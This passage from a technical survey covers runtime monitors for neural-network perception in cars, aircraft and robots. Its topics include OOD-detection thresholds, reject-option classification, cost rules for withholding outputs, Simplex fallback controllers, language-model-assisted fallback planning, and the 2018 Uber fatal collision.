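A single threshold for a whole run may be too loose in quiet phases, since scores can rise and fall even when a task goes well. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) therefore uses a threshold that changes over the run while still limiting the share of successful runs with a false alarm. *ReAP* (2026) compares thresholds that depend on the time elapsed, the share of the task completed or the current stage. The guarantees are often approximate in practice. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* describes its guarantee as approximate when robots perform a different task from those in the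 calibration runs, and *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) describes its own as approximate because it omits the correction for a limited number of runs.

### Thresholds that follow driving conditions

A car's driving conditions change, though not in fixed stages. In *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo and Su (2025) studied networks that forecast where nearby road users will go. Their method monitors forecast errors, which a vehicle can measure only after seeing where the road users went. It therefore judges current conditions from earlier forecasts and can't check the latest one.

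Across two forecasting networks and three sets of real traffic recordings, the errors fell into a low-error mode and a high-error mode, with 6% to 42% in the high-error mode. A threshold that suits a quiet motorway would cause false alarms at a busy junction, while one that suits the junction would raise alarms slowly on the motorway.

For each new error $e_t$, the method first picks the more probable mode $m$. It then sets a threshold using the spread of the last 50 errors in that mode, and updates a separate CUSUM total for the mode:

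$$S_t^{(m)} = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1}^{(m)} + \ln\frac{g(e_t)}{f_m(e_t)}\right)$$

Here $f_m$ describes the usual errors in mode $m$, and $g$ describes the errors expected after a shift. An error that is more probable under $g$ than under $f_m$ raises the total.

Guo and Su simulated several patterns of switching between modes and compared the method with an ordinary CUSUM, which uses one description of errors and one threshold. The table gives the average delay in time steps.

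| How the mode changes | Ordinary CUSUM | CUSUM by mode |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| Changes at random, independently at each step | 13.8 | 12.9 |
| Depends on the previous mode | 18.7 | 11.2 |
| Follows no fixed pattern | 17.2 | 12.0 |

The method helps most when each mode lasts for a while and then changes, which is the most realistic pattern for city driving. It makes little difference when the mode never changes.

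A second experiment varied how much information the detector had about the shift. The delay was 8.2 steps with the full distribution of errors after the shift, 9.1 with only their mean and variance, and 12.4 with neither. The false alarm rate, which Guo and Su define as one divided by the average time to a false alarm, stayed between 0.034 and 0.036, or about one false alarm every 29 steps. In the switching simulations, the method went more than 2,000 steps between false alarms when the mode depended on the previous one. The short delays in the second experiment therefore came with far more false alarms than would be acceptable in most vehicles.

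The OOD data also limit the conclusions. The researchers altered recorded trajectories to make the forecasts worse from a known moment onward. This makes detection delays easy to measure, but natural shifts may begin more gradually.

### Choosing a threshold without knowing the threat

Engineers who have examples of a likely threat can tune the threshold on them. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested how much this helps and how to set the threshold without such examples. They applied four checks (softmax, energy, Mahalanobis distance and a box monitor) to six image classifiers, with nine threats for each. They used the same kinds of threat as Guérin and colleagues, and the goal was again to reject wrong outputs, not OOD inputs.

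Researchers tuned each threshold on in-distribution data alone, then with added examples of the actual threat, the other eight threats, or all nine. Tuning with the actual threat worked best. When that threat was unknown, in-distribution data alone worked better than adding the other threats. Those threats included heavily altered images that the network still classified correctly and almost invisible attacks that caused errors. Adding them made the scores of correct and wrong outputs overlap more, which moved the threshold away from a good value for the actual threat.

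The measure that engineers optimise matters too. F1, a common choice, combines precision (the share of rejected outputs that are wrong) with recall (the share of wrong outputs that the check rejects). Suppose 60 of 100 outputs in the tuning data are wrong. Rejecting all 100 gives an F1 of 0.75. A threshold that rejects 36 wrong outputs and only 4 correct ones gives 0.72, so F1 favours rejecting everything. This happened in 116 of 864 runs. Dang and colleagues had better results with the g-mean:

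$$\text{g-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{share of correct outputs accepted}}$$

In the example, rejecting everything scores 0 and the more selective threshold scores 0.73. Choosing the threshold by g-mean also gave more balanced results than the usual practice of accepting 95% of correct outputs.

The g-mean does not account for how rare errors are or how many inputs arrive each hour. It is higher for a threshold that catches 80% of errors and rejects 10% of correct outputs (0.85) than for one that catches 60% and rejects 1% (0.77). At 20 frames a second, the first threshold would reject about 7,200 correct outputs an hour if nearly all outputs were correct. For a controller, it is safer to decide first how many false alarms the system can tolerate, given the consequences of responding to each one, and then to choose the check that catches the most errors within that limit.

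## When should the output for a flagged input be withheld?

After a flag, a controller can still act on the network's output, or it can withhold the output and use a fallback, such as slowing to a stop. Suppose that acting on a wrong output costs $C_E$ on average, acting on a correct one costs nothing, and the fallback costs $C_F$ either way. If $q$ is the probability that a flagged output is wrong, acting on it has an expected cost of $qC_E$. Withholding is therefore cheaper when

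$$q > \frac{C_F}{C_E}$$

Suppose a wrong output causes a loss of 100 and the fallback a loss of 5. The controller should then withhold a flagged output if its probability of being wrong exceeds 5/100, or 0.05. If the only fallback is hard braking in traffic, with a loss of 40, the limit rises to 0.40. A controller whose flagged outputs are wrong 20% of the time should withhold them in the first case and act on them in the second.

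The rule depends on how often flagged outputs are wrong, which a check's AUROC does not measure. In the earlier camera example, fewer than 1% of the flagged inputs were OOD. If the network was wrong on all of those and right on the rest, $q$ would be below 0.01. That is too low to justify a fallback with a loss of 5, so the engineers would need a better check, a stricter threshold or a response with a smaller loss.

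### Chow's rule and selective classification

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the optimal rule for a classifier that may reject an input instead of labelling it. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state the rule as rejecting an input when the expected loss from the classifier's best answer exceeds the loss assigned to rejection. This is the same comparison, applied to each input separately instead of to all flagged inputs as a group.

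In selective classification, a model may decline to answer. Researchers evaluate such models by coverage, the share of outputs that the system accepts, and selective risk, the average loss on those outputs. Suppose 900 of a network's 1,000 outputs each have a 1% chance of being wrong and the other 100 each have a 30% chance. Accepting everything leads to about 39 errors, a selective risk of 3.9%. Rejecting the 100 doubtful outputs lowers coverage to 90% and selective risk to 1%.

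If each error carries a penalty of 100, accepting every output gives a total penalty of 3,900. Rejecting the doubtful outputs reduces the total to 1,400 if each rejection carries a penalty of 5, but raises it to 4,900 if each rejection means hard braking, with a penalty of 40.

It can be hard to weigh harms as different as a delay and an injury. Engineers can instead set a maximum selective risk or a minimum coverage. Franc and colleagues proved that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule, which accepts outputs whose expected loss is below some threshold.

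A limit on selective risk has a weakness when used in control, because it applies only to the average risk of the accepted outputs. With a 2% limit in the example, the rule with the highest coverage accepts the 900 safer outputs and about 32 of the doubtful ones, chosen at random. Each of those 32 has a 30% chance of being wrong. A limit on the risk of each output would exclude them.

Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule is no longer optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Distribution shift makes the problem worse. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested selective classifiers under several shifts, including cancer images from a different hospital system. The classifiers made wrong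 predictions with high confidence, so the paper recommends adding a check for shift or a score that ranks outputs more reliably.

Doku (2026) shows in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* that raising the confidence threshold never lowers accuracy on the accepted outputs if and only if no confidence band is more accurate than all the outputs above it combined. If outputs with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9 are right 95% of the time and those above 0.9 only 90%, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 discards the more accurate group. Doku found such reversals in film recommendations when the test data came from a later period. Rejecting those recommendations by a confidence score based on the number of past ratings worked no better than rejecting them at random. Engineers can test for the same reversals in recorded drives, although controlling a vehicle is very different from recommending films.

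### Combining likely error with likely unfamiliarity

A classifier's estimated chance of error is least trustworthy on unfamiliar inputs, so several teams have added a term for unfamiliarity. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the optimal rule for a stream that mixes familiar and unfamiliar inputs. It rejects an input when

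$$(1-a-b)\,(1-p_{\max}) + b\,\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})} > a$$

Here $p_{\max}$ is the true probability of the most likely familiar class. The penalties are $a$ for rejecting a familiar input, $b$ for accepting an unfamiliar one, and $1-a-b$ for mislabelling a familiar input. They also reflect how common unfamiliar inputs are.

Suppose $a$ is 0.05 and $b$ is 0.15. An input with a 2% chance of error and a density ratio of 0.3 scores 0.016 + 0.045 = 0.061. Neither term alone exceeds 0.05, but their sum does, so the system should reject the input. If $b$ is zero, the rule becomes Chow's, which rejects an input when its chance of error exceeds $a/(1-a)$.

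Softmax confidence can't replace the second term, because it only compares the known classes with one another. If three known classes are equally likely, each gets one third, whether the chance of an unknown class is 1% or 99%.

Computing the density ratio requires knowledge of the unfamiliar inputs, so Narasimhan and colleagues tested a version that substitutes existing scores for the two ideal quantities. On a CIFAR-100 network, they measured a weighted risk that counts both misclassified familiar images and accepted unfamiliar ones, averaged over different rejection rates. With house numbers as the unfamiliar images, combining softmax with a residual score reduced this risk from 0.318 to 0.204. With textures, the same combination raised it from 0.350 to 0.461. Replacing the residual with a score based on the size of the features lowered the risk for textures to 0.241, so even with the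 optimal formula, the result depends on the quality of the OOD score.

In *SCOD*, Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) derived a similar rule and proved that no algorithm can learn it in general from familiar data alone. They and Narasimhan's team suggest recording live inputs, which are an unlabelled mix of familiar and unfamiliar examples. A second classifier can learn to distinguish this mix from the training data, and its output gives an estimate of the density ratio. But the recordings must contain the kind of unfamiliar input that arrives later. In Narasimhan and colleagues' tests, this approach often did worse than combining existing scores when the unfamiliar images in training and testing came from different sources.

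In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) compare how typical an input is of those the network gets right, $p_c(x)$, with how typical it is of those it gets wrong, $p_w(x)$, instead of dividing inputs into familiar and unfamiliar. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, withholding outputs when the ratio $p_c/p_w$ is low lets through the fewest errors for any given share of correct outputs withheld.

The cost rule determines where to set the limit. If a share $e$ of all outputs is wrong, the controller should withhold an output when

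$$\frac{p_w(x)}{p_c(x)} > \frac{C_F}{C_E - C_F}\cdot\frac{1-e}{e}$$

If withholding an output costs 5, releasing a wrong one costs 100, and 1% of outputs are wrong, an output should be withheld when the check's result is at least about 5.2 times as likely for a wrong output as for a correct one. If the error rate rises to 4% in fog, a ratio of about 1.3 is enough. The best threshold therefore depends on driving conditions, even when the costs and the check stay the same.

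Heng and Soh estimate the ratio with two Mahalanobis distances, one to the training examples that the network classified correctly and one to those it misclassified. They tested this on ImageNet and altered versions of it, averaging the error rate among accepted outputs over all levels of coverage. The average was 5.60% with the ordinary Mahalanobis score and 4.18% with the new score. But the gap between the two largest logits, which takes almost no computation, gave 4.11%, and combining it with the new score gave 3.86%. The method also needs misclassified training examples, which are scarce when a network classifies nearly all its training data correctly.

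### When does withholding help?

Withholding the output helps only if the flag predicts errors, a safer fallback exists, the system can switch to it in time, and the false alarms are tolerable.

A check can sometimes test the output itself for signs of error. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) adapted an integrity check from satellite navigation. A satellite receiver uses more signals than it needs to calculate its position, so it can detect a fault when the signals don't all fit a single position. The landing network similarly locates several points on the runway and estimates the uncertainty of each, and the check rejects outputs whose points don't fit together. The check could still miss an error that shifts all the points consistently.

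The other conditions depend as much on the response as on the check. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with simulated robot arms, controlled by networks that turned camera images and a written instruction into movements. The team saved the simulation's state every few steps, returned to each saved state, and compared the results of continuing and of intervening, running 128,340 such continuations in total. Their monitors looked for signs of failure, such as an arm that had stopped moving, and not for OOD inputs as such.

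A fallback that is safer for one system can be worse than doing nothing for another. In one set of 66 failures, only 14 had at least one saved state from which continuing without intervention succeeded at least half the time. A fixed recovery routine, in which the arm paused, released its grip if necessary and pulled back before resuming, raised the number of such failures to 33. But on a deliberately weakened network, the same routine lowered the number from 51 to 41 of 87 failures.

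Alarms also came late. With the recovery routine, the last recoverable state was typically at step 64, but the monitor for stalled movement raised its alarm at step 133 on average. In tests without the recovery routine, even random alarms would have come too late in roughly 73% of the recoverable failures, so there was often little time for a useful response.

To find how many false alarms were tolerable, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues considered a system that stops after an alarm, resets and tries again. It breaks even at a false alarm rate of

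$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\text{average saving per failure}}{\text{extra cost per false alarm}}$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts that fail. They set the cost of one reset at 1 and the time for a typical successful attempt at 0.1. With a failure rate of 13.7%, the monitor for stalled movement saved about 0.079 per failure, while each false alarm cost about 1.24. The break-even rate was therefore only 1%. Engineers had aimed for 5%, and the actual rate was 7.25%.

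In the two main tests, even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would do better than never intervening only if its false alarm rate stayed below 2.0 to 3.3%. None of the monitors tested was shown to achieve this improvement. A monitor did slightly better than never intervening on a weakened network that failed in 34% of attempts.

These limits are strict partly because every failure in the study was a timeout, so stopping early saved only time. If a failed attempt could injure someone, a correct alarm could prevent that injury, and more false alarms would be acceptable.

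### Responses short of withholding

A weak flag can be useful if the response to it is less disruptive. The system can log the input and act as usual, leave wider safety margins, slow down, or ask another sensor. In the robot study, using the recovery routine instead of a full reset reduced the monitors' excess cost by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4 with the same alarms, but the main tests still did not show a benefit over never intervening.

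The cost rule also applies to such responses. Suppose that an error costs 100, withholding costs 5, and slowing down costs 1 and halves the harm from an error. Consulting a second sensor costs 0.5. This sensor catches 90% of errors and wrongly contradicts 5% of correct outputs, and the system uses the fallback whenever the sensors disagree. The table gives the expected cost of each response for three values of $q$, the chance that the flagged output is wrong.

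| Response | $q = 0.005$ | $q = 0.05$ | $q = 0.40$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the input and act | 0.50 | 5.00 | 40.00 |
| Slow down and act | 1.25 | 3.50 | 21.00 |
| Ask a second sensor | 0.82 | 1.46 | 6.45 |
| Withhold at once | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Logging is the least disruptive response to the weakest flag, and the recordings can help improve the check. For the middle flag, checking a second sensor is best, and if there isn't one, slowing down is better than withholding the output. Wider margins, like slowing down, reduce the harm from an error at some loss of efficiency, but the controller still uses the suspect output.

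Being able to slow down raises the limit for withholding from 0.05 to 0.08, and the second sensor raises it to about 0.30. But if fog affects both sensors and the second catches only half of the errors, the limit with the second sensor falls back to 0.08. Checking the second sensor also takes time, so it doesn't help if its reading arrives after the controller has to act.

### Three checks on a landing system

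Coverage and selective risk do not account for the harm that a rejection can cause. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) propose measures that do in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. They score what happens after each output for both safety and mission progress, then compare three systems: one without a monitor, one with a monitor, and one whose perception is always correct.

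- **Safety gain** is the improvement in safety that the monitor brings.
- **Residual hazard** is how far the monitored system still falls short of one with perfect perception.
- **Availability cost** is the progress that the system loses because of the monitor.

Safety gain can be negative, for instance if needless emergency braking causes more collisions than the monitor prevents. Scoring full outcomes requires modeling what the vehicle and its surroundings do next, so engineers usually have to approximate those outcomes.

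In their runway study, Dario and colleagues used a simple approximation that treats each image separately and counts every error and every needless rejection equally. Safety gain is then the share of all images on which the network is wrong and the monitor rejects its output. Residual hazard is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor accepts the output, and availability cost is the share on which the monitor rejects a correct output.

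They applied three checks in sequence to the 2,212 ordinary test images:

1. **Approach path.** This check uses the aircraft's position and orientation, which GPS and motion sensors could supply in flight. It rejects an image taken outside the specified approach, for example more than 3 nautical miles from the runway or with the aircraft rolled by more than 10 degrees.
2. **Image properties.** The four-property check described earlier needs only the image, so it can run before the network.
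3. **Logit boxes.** The box check described earlier runs last, because it needs the network's logits.

The last column, calculated from the study's figures, gives the number of images rejected for each error caught.

| Checks | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Rejections per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | |
| Approach path | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 4.5 |
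| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 4.7 |
| Logit boxes | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 2.7 |
| Approach path and logit boxes | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 3.7 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 4.2 |

Using all three checks nearly halved the hazard, from 0.202 to 0.105. The checks rejected 40.8% of the images, catching errors on 9.7% and needlessly rejecting 31.1%. If every rejection is equally harmful, using them is worthwhile only if an error is more than 0.408/0.097, or about 4.2, times as harmful as a rejection.

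The checks accepted 59.2% of the images, and the network was wrong on nearly 18% of those. If an error is more than about 5.6 times as harmful as a rejection, withholding every output and not using the network at all would do less harm. A serious landing error would surely exceed that ratio.

This calculation is rough because an aircraft receives a stream of images. Losing one may matter little if the next is usable, but losing fifty in a row may force the pilot to abandon the landing. The study's definition of an error is also strict, and a slightly misplaced box does not necessarily endanger the aircraft.

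The image-property check added little on ordinary images. Adding it to the other two checks rejected another 13.1% of images, about 18% of which were errors. Rejecting the same number at random from the images the other two accepted would have caught about as many errors.

It did much better on images the team had degraded. The approach-path check can't detect such changes because the aircraft's recorded position stays the same, so Dario and colleagues compared only the other two. The figures below are shares of the images.

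| Degradation | Network wrong | Image properties: errors missed | Image properties: needless rejections | Logit boxes: errors missed | Logit boxes: needless rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 0.242 | 0.153 | 0.311 | 0.192 | 0.076 |
| Heavy fog | 0.293 | 0.012 | 0.666 | 0.213 | 0.090 |
| Light noise | 0.319 | 0.000 | 0.679 | 0.280 | 0.114 |
| Heavy noise | 0.816 | 0.000 | 0.184 | 0.769 | 0.085 |
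| Medium frosted-glass blur | 0.386 | 0.327 | 0.134 | 0.326 | 0.108 |

Under heavy noise, the image-property check rejected every image, which was mostly right because the network was wrong on 82% of them. In heavy fog, it rejected 95% of the images, although the network was right on about 70% of those. The logit boxes were more selective in heavy fog, where the network was wrong on nearly half of the images they rejected, but they missed most of the errors. Neither check worked well on the frosted-glass blur.

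Dario and colleagues accept a high rejection rate for degraded images because such conditions are rare. But fog can last for an entire approach, so even if few outputs are rejected across all flights, one flight could lose the system completely. The loss matters less in this study because the specified operating conditions exclude fog, so the aircraft should not be relying on the network then.

The needless rejections of ordinary images have no such justification. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability with these monitors is still "insufficient for deployment in safety-critical systems" and call the loss of availability a major open challenge for all three kinds of check.

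## What should the controller do once an output is withheld?

A classifier can decline to label a photograph and return nothing, but a vehicle keeps moving without a new command. At 20 m/s, a car travels one metre in every 50 ms control cycle with its steering and brakes where the last command put them, so holding that command is also an action.

Suppose a car is driving straight at 20 m/s when the check flags an image, and the software keeps the steering angle fixed. If the road starts to curve with a radius of 200 m, the car leaves its path by about $(vt)^2/2R$, where $v$ is the speed, $t$ the time since the curve began and $R$ the radius. The car is off by 1 cm after 0.1 s, 25 cm after 0.5 s and 4 m, more than a lane's width, after 2 s.

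### Comparing the fallbacks

| Fallback | Time it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last safe command | None | The command goes out of date, or was already wrong |
| Simpler verified controller | One control cycle, if it is already running | It takes over too late, or relies on the same faulty sensor |
| Controlled stop | 4 s and 40 m from 20 m/s, braking at 5 m/s² | Another vehicle hits the car from behind, or the car stops somewhere dangerous |
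| Redundant sensor | One new reading | Fog or glare affects both sensors |
| Human takeover | Several seconds | The person isn't watching, or needs too long to understand the situation |

The controller can reasonably repeat its last command for a few cycles, long enough to consult another sensor or start braking. This is riskier when the alarm built up over many frames, because the latest commands may already be based on bad outputs.

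A machine that can't stop needs another safe condition it can remain in indefinitely. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a fixed-wing aircraft flying in a safe circle and a spacecraft entering a safe orbit.

### The Simplex architecture

Simplex is a standard design for handing control to a simpler controller. Its originator, Lui Sha, explains the principle in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with a sorting example. He runs a fast program that nobody can verify, then checks that the result is in order. If the list is wrong or late, a slow but verified program does the sorting.

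A steering command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Simplex asks instead whether the machine could still recover after carrying it out. The design has four parts:

1. **An untrusted controller**, such as a neural network, proposes a command in every cycle.
2. **A trusted controller**, which engineers have verified in advance, stands ready to take over. It may do nothing but brake.
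3. **The recoverable states** are those from which the trusted controller can keep the machine safe from then on.
4. **A switching test** predicts the state that the proposed command would lead to. If that state is recoverable, the command goes through. Otherwise, the trusted controller takes over.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give the example of a rover whose trusted controller brakes as hard as it can. A state is recoverable if the braking distance is shorter than the distance $d$ to the nearest obstacle:

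$$\frac{v^2}{2a_{\max}} < d$$

A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop. The test also has to allow for the distance and speed the car could gain during the next control cycle. If the network accelerates at 3 m/s² for 50 ms, the car travels about 1 m and then needs about 25.4 m to stop. The trusted controller must therefore take over when an obstacle is closer than about 26.4 m.

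Engineers can build this margin into the test by shrinking the recoverable region based on how fast the state can change in one time step, as *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes. They can also simulate the next step, or calculate every state the machine could reach in it.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* stresses that the trusted controller doesn't have to match the network's abilities. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777, the normal flight software is complex and highly optimised, and the secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the limits that this simpler controller can handle.

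For complex machines, calculating all the recoverable states in advance may be impractical. The software can instead simulate the fallback manoeuvre from the current state and check that it ends safely, although the simulation gets less reliable the further ahead it runs. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the fallback controller, so that controller can also be a neural network.

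A weakness of Simplex is that its switching test requires accurate obstacle positions. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers have access to the full state of the system, but if a camera network supplies the distance to the nearest obstacle and misses a pedestrian, the test will approve a command to drive straight on. A prediction-time check can help by flagging the distance as unreliable. The trusted controller then needs another source, such as radar, or has to use a worst-case distance.

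The trusted controller also depends on a model of the machine. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how the system moves, so the original design may no longer work. If worn brakes halve the car's deceleration to 4 m/s², it needs 50 m to stop, and a test still set for 25 m will switch too late.

### Why a flag can come too late

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes a car approaching a wall. In some states, the car hasn't hit the wall yet but is already going too fast to stop in time. No fallback can prevent the crash from those states, even if engineers have verified it thoroughly.

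Suppose an unfamiliar obstacle comes into view 40 m ahead of the car. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s and needs 25 m to stop, the controller has 0.75 s before a collision becomes unavoidable.

| Delay before braking | Distance left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (one frame) | 39 m | Stops with 14 m to spare |
| 0.6 s (12 frames) | 28 m | Stops with 3 m to spare |
| 0.9 s (18 frames) | 22 m | Hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s |
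| 3 s (a slow human takeover) | None | Hits the obstacle at 20 m/s |

The 18-frame delay is realistic: Cai and Koutsoukos's reconstruction detector needed about that long to raise an alarm in heavy rain.

Engineers can allow for a known delay $\tau$ by limiting the speed, so that the car can still stop within the distance $D$ at which it can see an obstacle:

$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a_{\max}} \le D$$

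With a delay of 0.9 s, the limit is about 19 m/s, only slightly below the original speed. With a 3 s human takeover, it is about 11 m/s (39 km/h). A slow fallback can therefore reduce performance even when the check never raises an alarm.

### Returning control to the network

In the traditional Simplex design, the trusted controller stays in charge once it has taken over, which is safe but may end the mission. Later designs return control. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), for example, the network resumes when the system is safe and stable.

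If control returns as soon as the switching test passes, the network may immediately push the machine back across the boundary. Control could then alternate every few cycles, with the car braking and accelerating in turn. Phan and colleagues propose two rules to prevent this:

- **Look ahead.** Simulate the network in control for the next $T$ steps, and return control only if it would not trigger another switch.
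- **Require a margin.** Return control only when the state is well inside the boundary. In the braking example, the trusted controller might take over at 26.4 m and hand back control only when the nearest obstacle is more than 35 m away.

Looking ahead works less well after an OOD flag, because the software would have to predict the camera's future images. It is easier to use separate thresholds for withholding and resuming outputs. For example, the system might withhold outputs when the OOD score exceeds 4.2 and resume using them only after the score has stayed below 3 for 20 frames.

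Even this rule can leave a car stuck. If the car stops in front of the object that caused the flag, the object stays in view and the score stays high, so someone or something else has to decide whether the car can proceed.

### Keeping fallbacks open while a language model decides

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that uses a language model to decide what the controller should do once an output is withheld. AESOP combines a fast check with a slower judgement about whether a flagged scene is dangerous.

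**The fast check** runs in every time step. An object detector describes the scene in words, and a small language model converts the description into a vector $e_t$. The simplest version of the score compares this with stored vectors $e_i$ from normal operation:

$$s = -\max_i \frac{e_i^{\top} e_t}{\lVert e_i \rVert\,\lVert e_t \rVert}$$

A high score means that nothing in the robot's experience closely resembles the scene. In most of the experiments, the threshold was the 95th percentile of scores from normal operation.

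**The slow judgement** begins after a flag. A larger language model uses the description to select whether the robot continues or switches to one of its fallbacks, such as landing in a field. The design assumes that the answer arrives within $K$ time steps.

**The planner** makes sure that the fallbacks are still possible when the answer comes. In every step, it plans one path towards the goal and one to each available fallback site, under two conditions:

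$$u^{i}_{t} = u^{0}_{t}, \qquad u^{i}_{t+k} = u^{j}_{t+k} \quad \text{for } k = 0, \dots, K$$

Here $u^0$ is the sequence of commands for the normal path, and $u^i$ and $u^j$ are those for any two fallbacks. The left-hand condition makes every path begin with the same command, so the robot can take one more normal step without losing its fallbacks. The right-hand condition makes the fallback paths identical for the first $K$ steps. After a flag, the robot can follow this shared section while it waits, without committing to one site. In practice, the robot usually slows down as it does so.

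Sinha and colleagues proved that, after a flag, the robot will reach the chosen site within the planning horizon plus one step. The proof assumes a correct model of the robot's motion, a feasible plan at the start, sites where the robot can remain safely, and an answer from the language model within $K$ steps. It doesn't guarantee that the fast check will detect the danger or that the language model will choose a good site.

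In each of 500 simulated drone flights, a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment. The language model took up to 1.5 s to answer, and the planner looked 4 s ahead.

| Planner | Flights that reached the chosen fallback site |
|---|---|
| Plans a fallback only after the answer arrives | 15% |
| Keeps fallback plans ready but ignores the delay | 23% |
| AESOP | 100% |

The middle result shows that having a fallback plan at the moment of the flag isn't enough. With that planner, the drone kept flying towards the goal while it waited for an answer, and the chosen site was often out of reach by the time the answer came. AESOP's 100% follows from its design, since the simulation met the theorem's assumptions. The 100% measures how often the drone reached the chosen site and doesn't show whether the site was the right choice.

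Sinha and colleagues tested that judgement separately on written descriptions of scenes around an air taxi. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 82% and 28%, respectively. Newer models will have different error rates, but a wrong judgement would still send the aircraft along a feasible path to the wrong place.

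In simulated driving, a version of the fast check that compared images directly had a false alarm rate of 5% when its stored data included the test routes. Without those routes, the rate rose to 57%, because the check flagged ordinary scenery on unfamiliar roads as new. Checks based on descriptions were less sensitive to scenery but depended on the object detector. Their accuracy was at best 70% with the detector's own descriptions, compared with 94% after the researchers corrected them.

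In the hardware tests, a real drone had to land on a red box, but it could also land on a blue box or hover in a holding zone. On the embedded computer, object detection took 0.025 s on average, the small language model 0.028 s and planning 0.023 s, so the system could run about ten times a second. A remote query took 3.1 s with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 18.9 s with GPT-4, which is longer than the planner's 10 s horizon.

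To choose $K$, the team sent GPT-3.5 Turbo 500 queries and took the 95th percentile of the response times, 4.3 s. The drone behaved as intended in each scenario. It landed on the red box when that box was free, diverted to the blue box when another drone was in the way, and went to the holding zone when both boxes were occupied. When an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered the check, the drone slowed down, waited for the model to dismiss the alarm, and landed normally.

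No answer arrived late in these flights, but a limit at the 95th percentile means about one query in 20 would exceed it. The guarantee doesn't cover those cases, so the system also needs a default fallback for when time runs out, which Sinha and colleagues leave to future work. The drone flew at less than 1 m/s. A car at 20 m/s would travel 86 m in 4.3 s and would have to keep its fallbacks available over that whole distance.

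FORTRESS, a follow-up system presented in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), does the slow reasoning before any flag. During normal flight, large models identify possible landing sites and list likely hazards, which took roughly 4 to 16 s per query. After a flag, the drone needed only 0.011 s to check for hazards and 1.28 s on average to plan a path. A fast vehicle would still need a safe action to take while it plans. The system also treats hazards as fixed circles and can't yet use a moving fallback, such as merging into another lane of traffic.

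### The Uber collision of March 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The vehicle was driving itself, with one human backup operator on board. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the final seconds from the vehicle's data.

| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
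|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Changed the classification to "other" |
| 4.2 | Changed it back to vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternated several times between vehicle and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Changed to "other" and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Changed to bicycle, recognised an emergency and began a 1 s delay |
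| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator turned the steering wheel |

Each time the system reclassified the pedestrian, it erased her tracking history. It then treated her as a new object and at first usually predicted that she would stay where she was. It also was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It therefore tracked her for over four seconds without predicting that she would enter the vehicle's path.

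Uber had added the one-second delay because of false alarms. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², the system delayed braking while it verified the hazard or the operator took over. If braking within the limit could no longer prevent the collision, the system would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

At 1.2 s, the vehicle was travelling at 19.3 m/s and had about 22 m left. The automated system could brake at no more than 7 m/s², so it needed at least 27 m and could no longer stop in time. The vehicle itself could brake at about 9 m/s², which would have stopped it in about 21 m if the brakes acted instantly. Immediate full braking might therefore have avoided the collision or greatly reduced its force, but the delay used up most of the remaining distance.

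The vehicle's factory-fitted emergency braking was the kind of simpler fallback that Simplex relies on, but Uber had switched it off because its radar could interfere with the test system's radar. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three.

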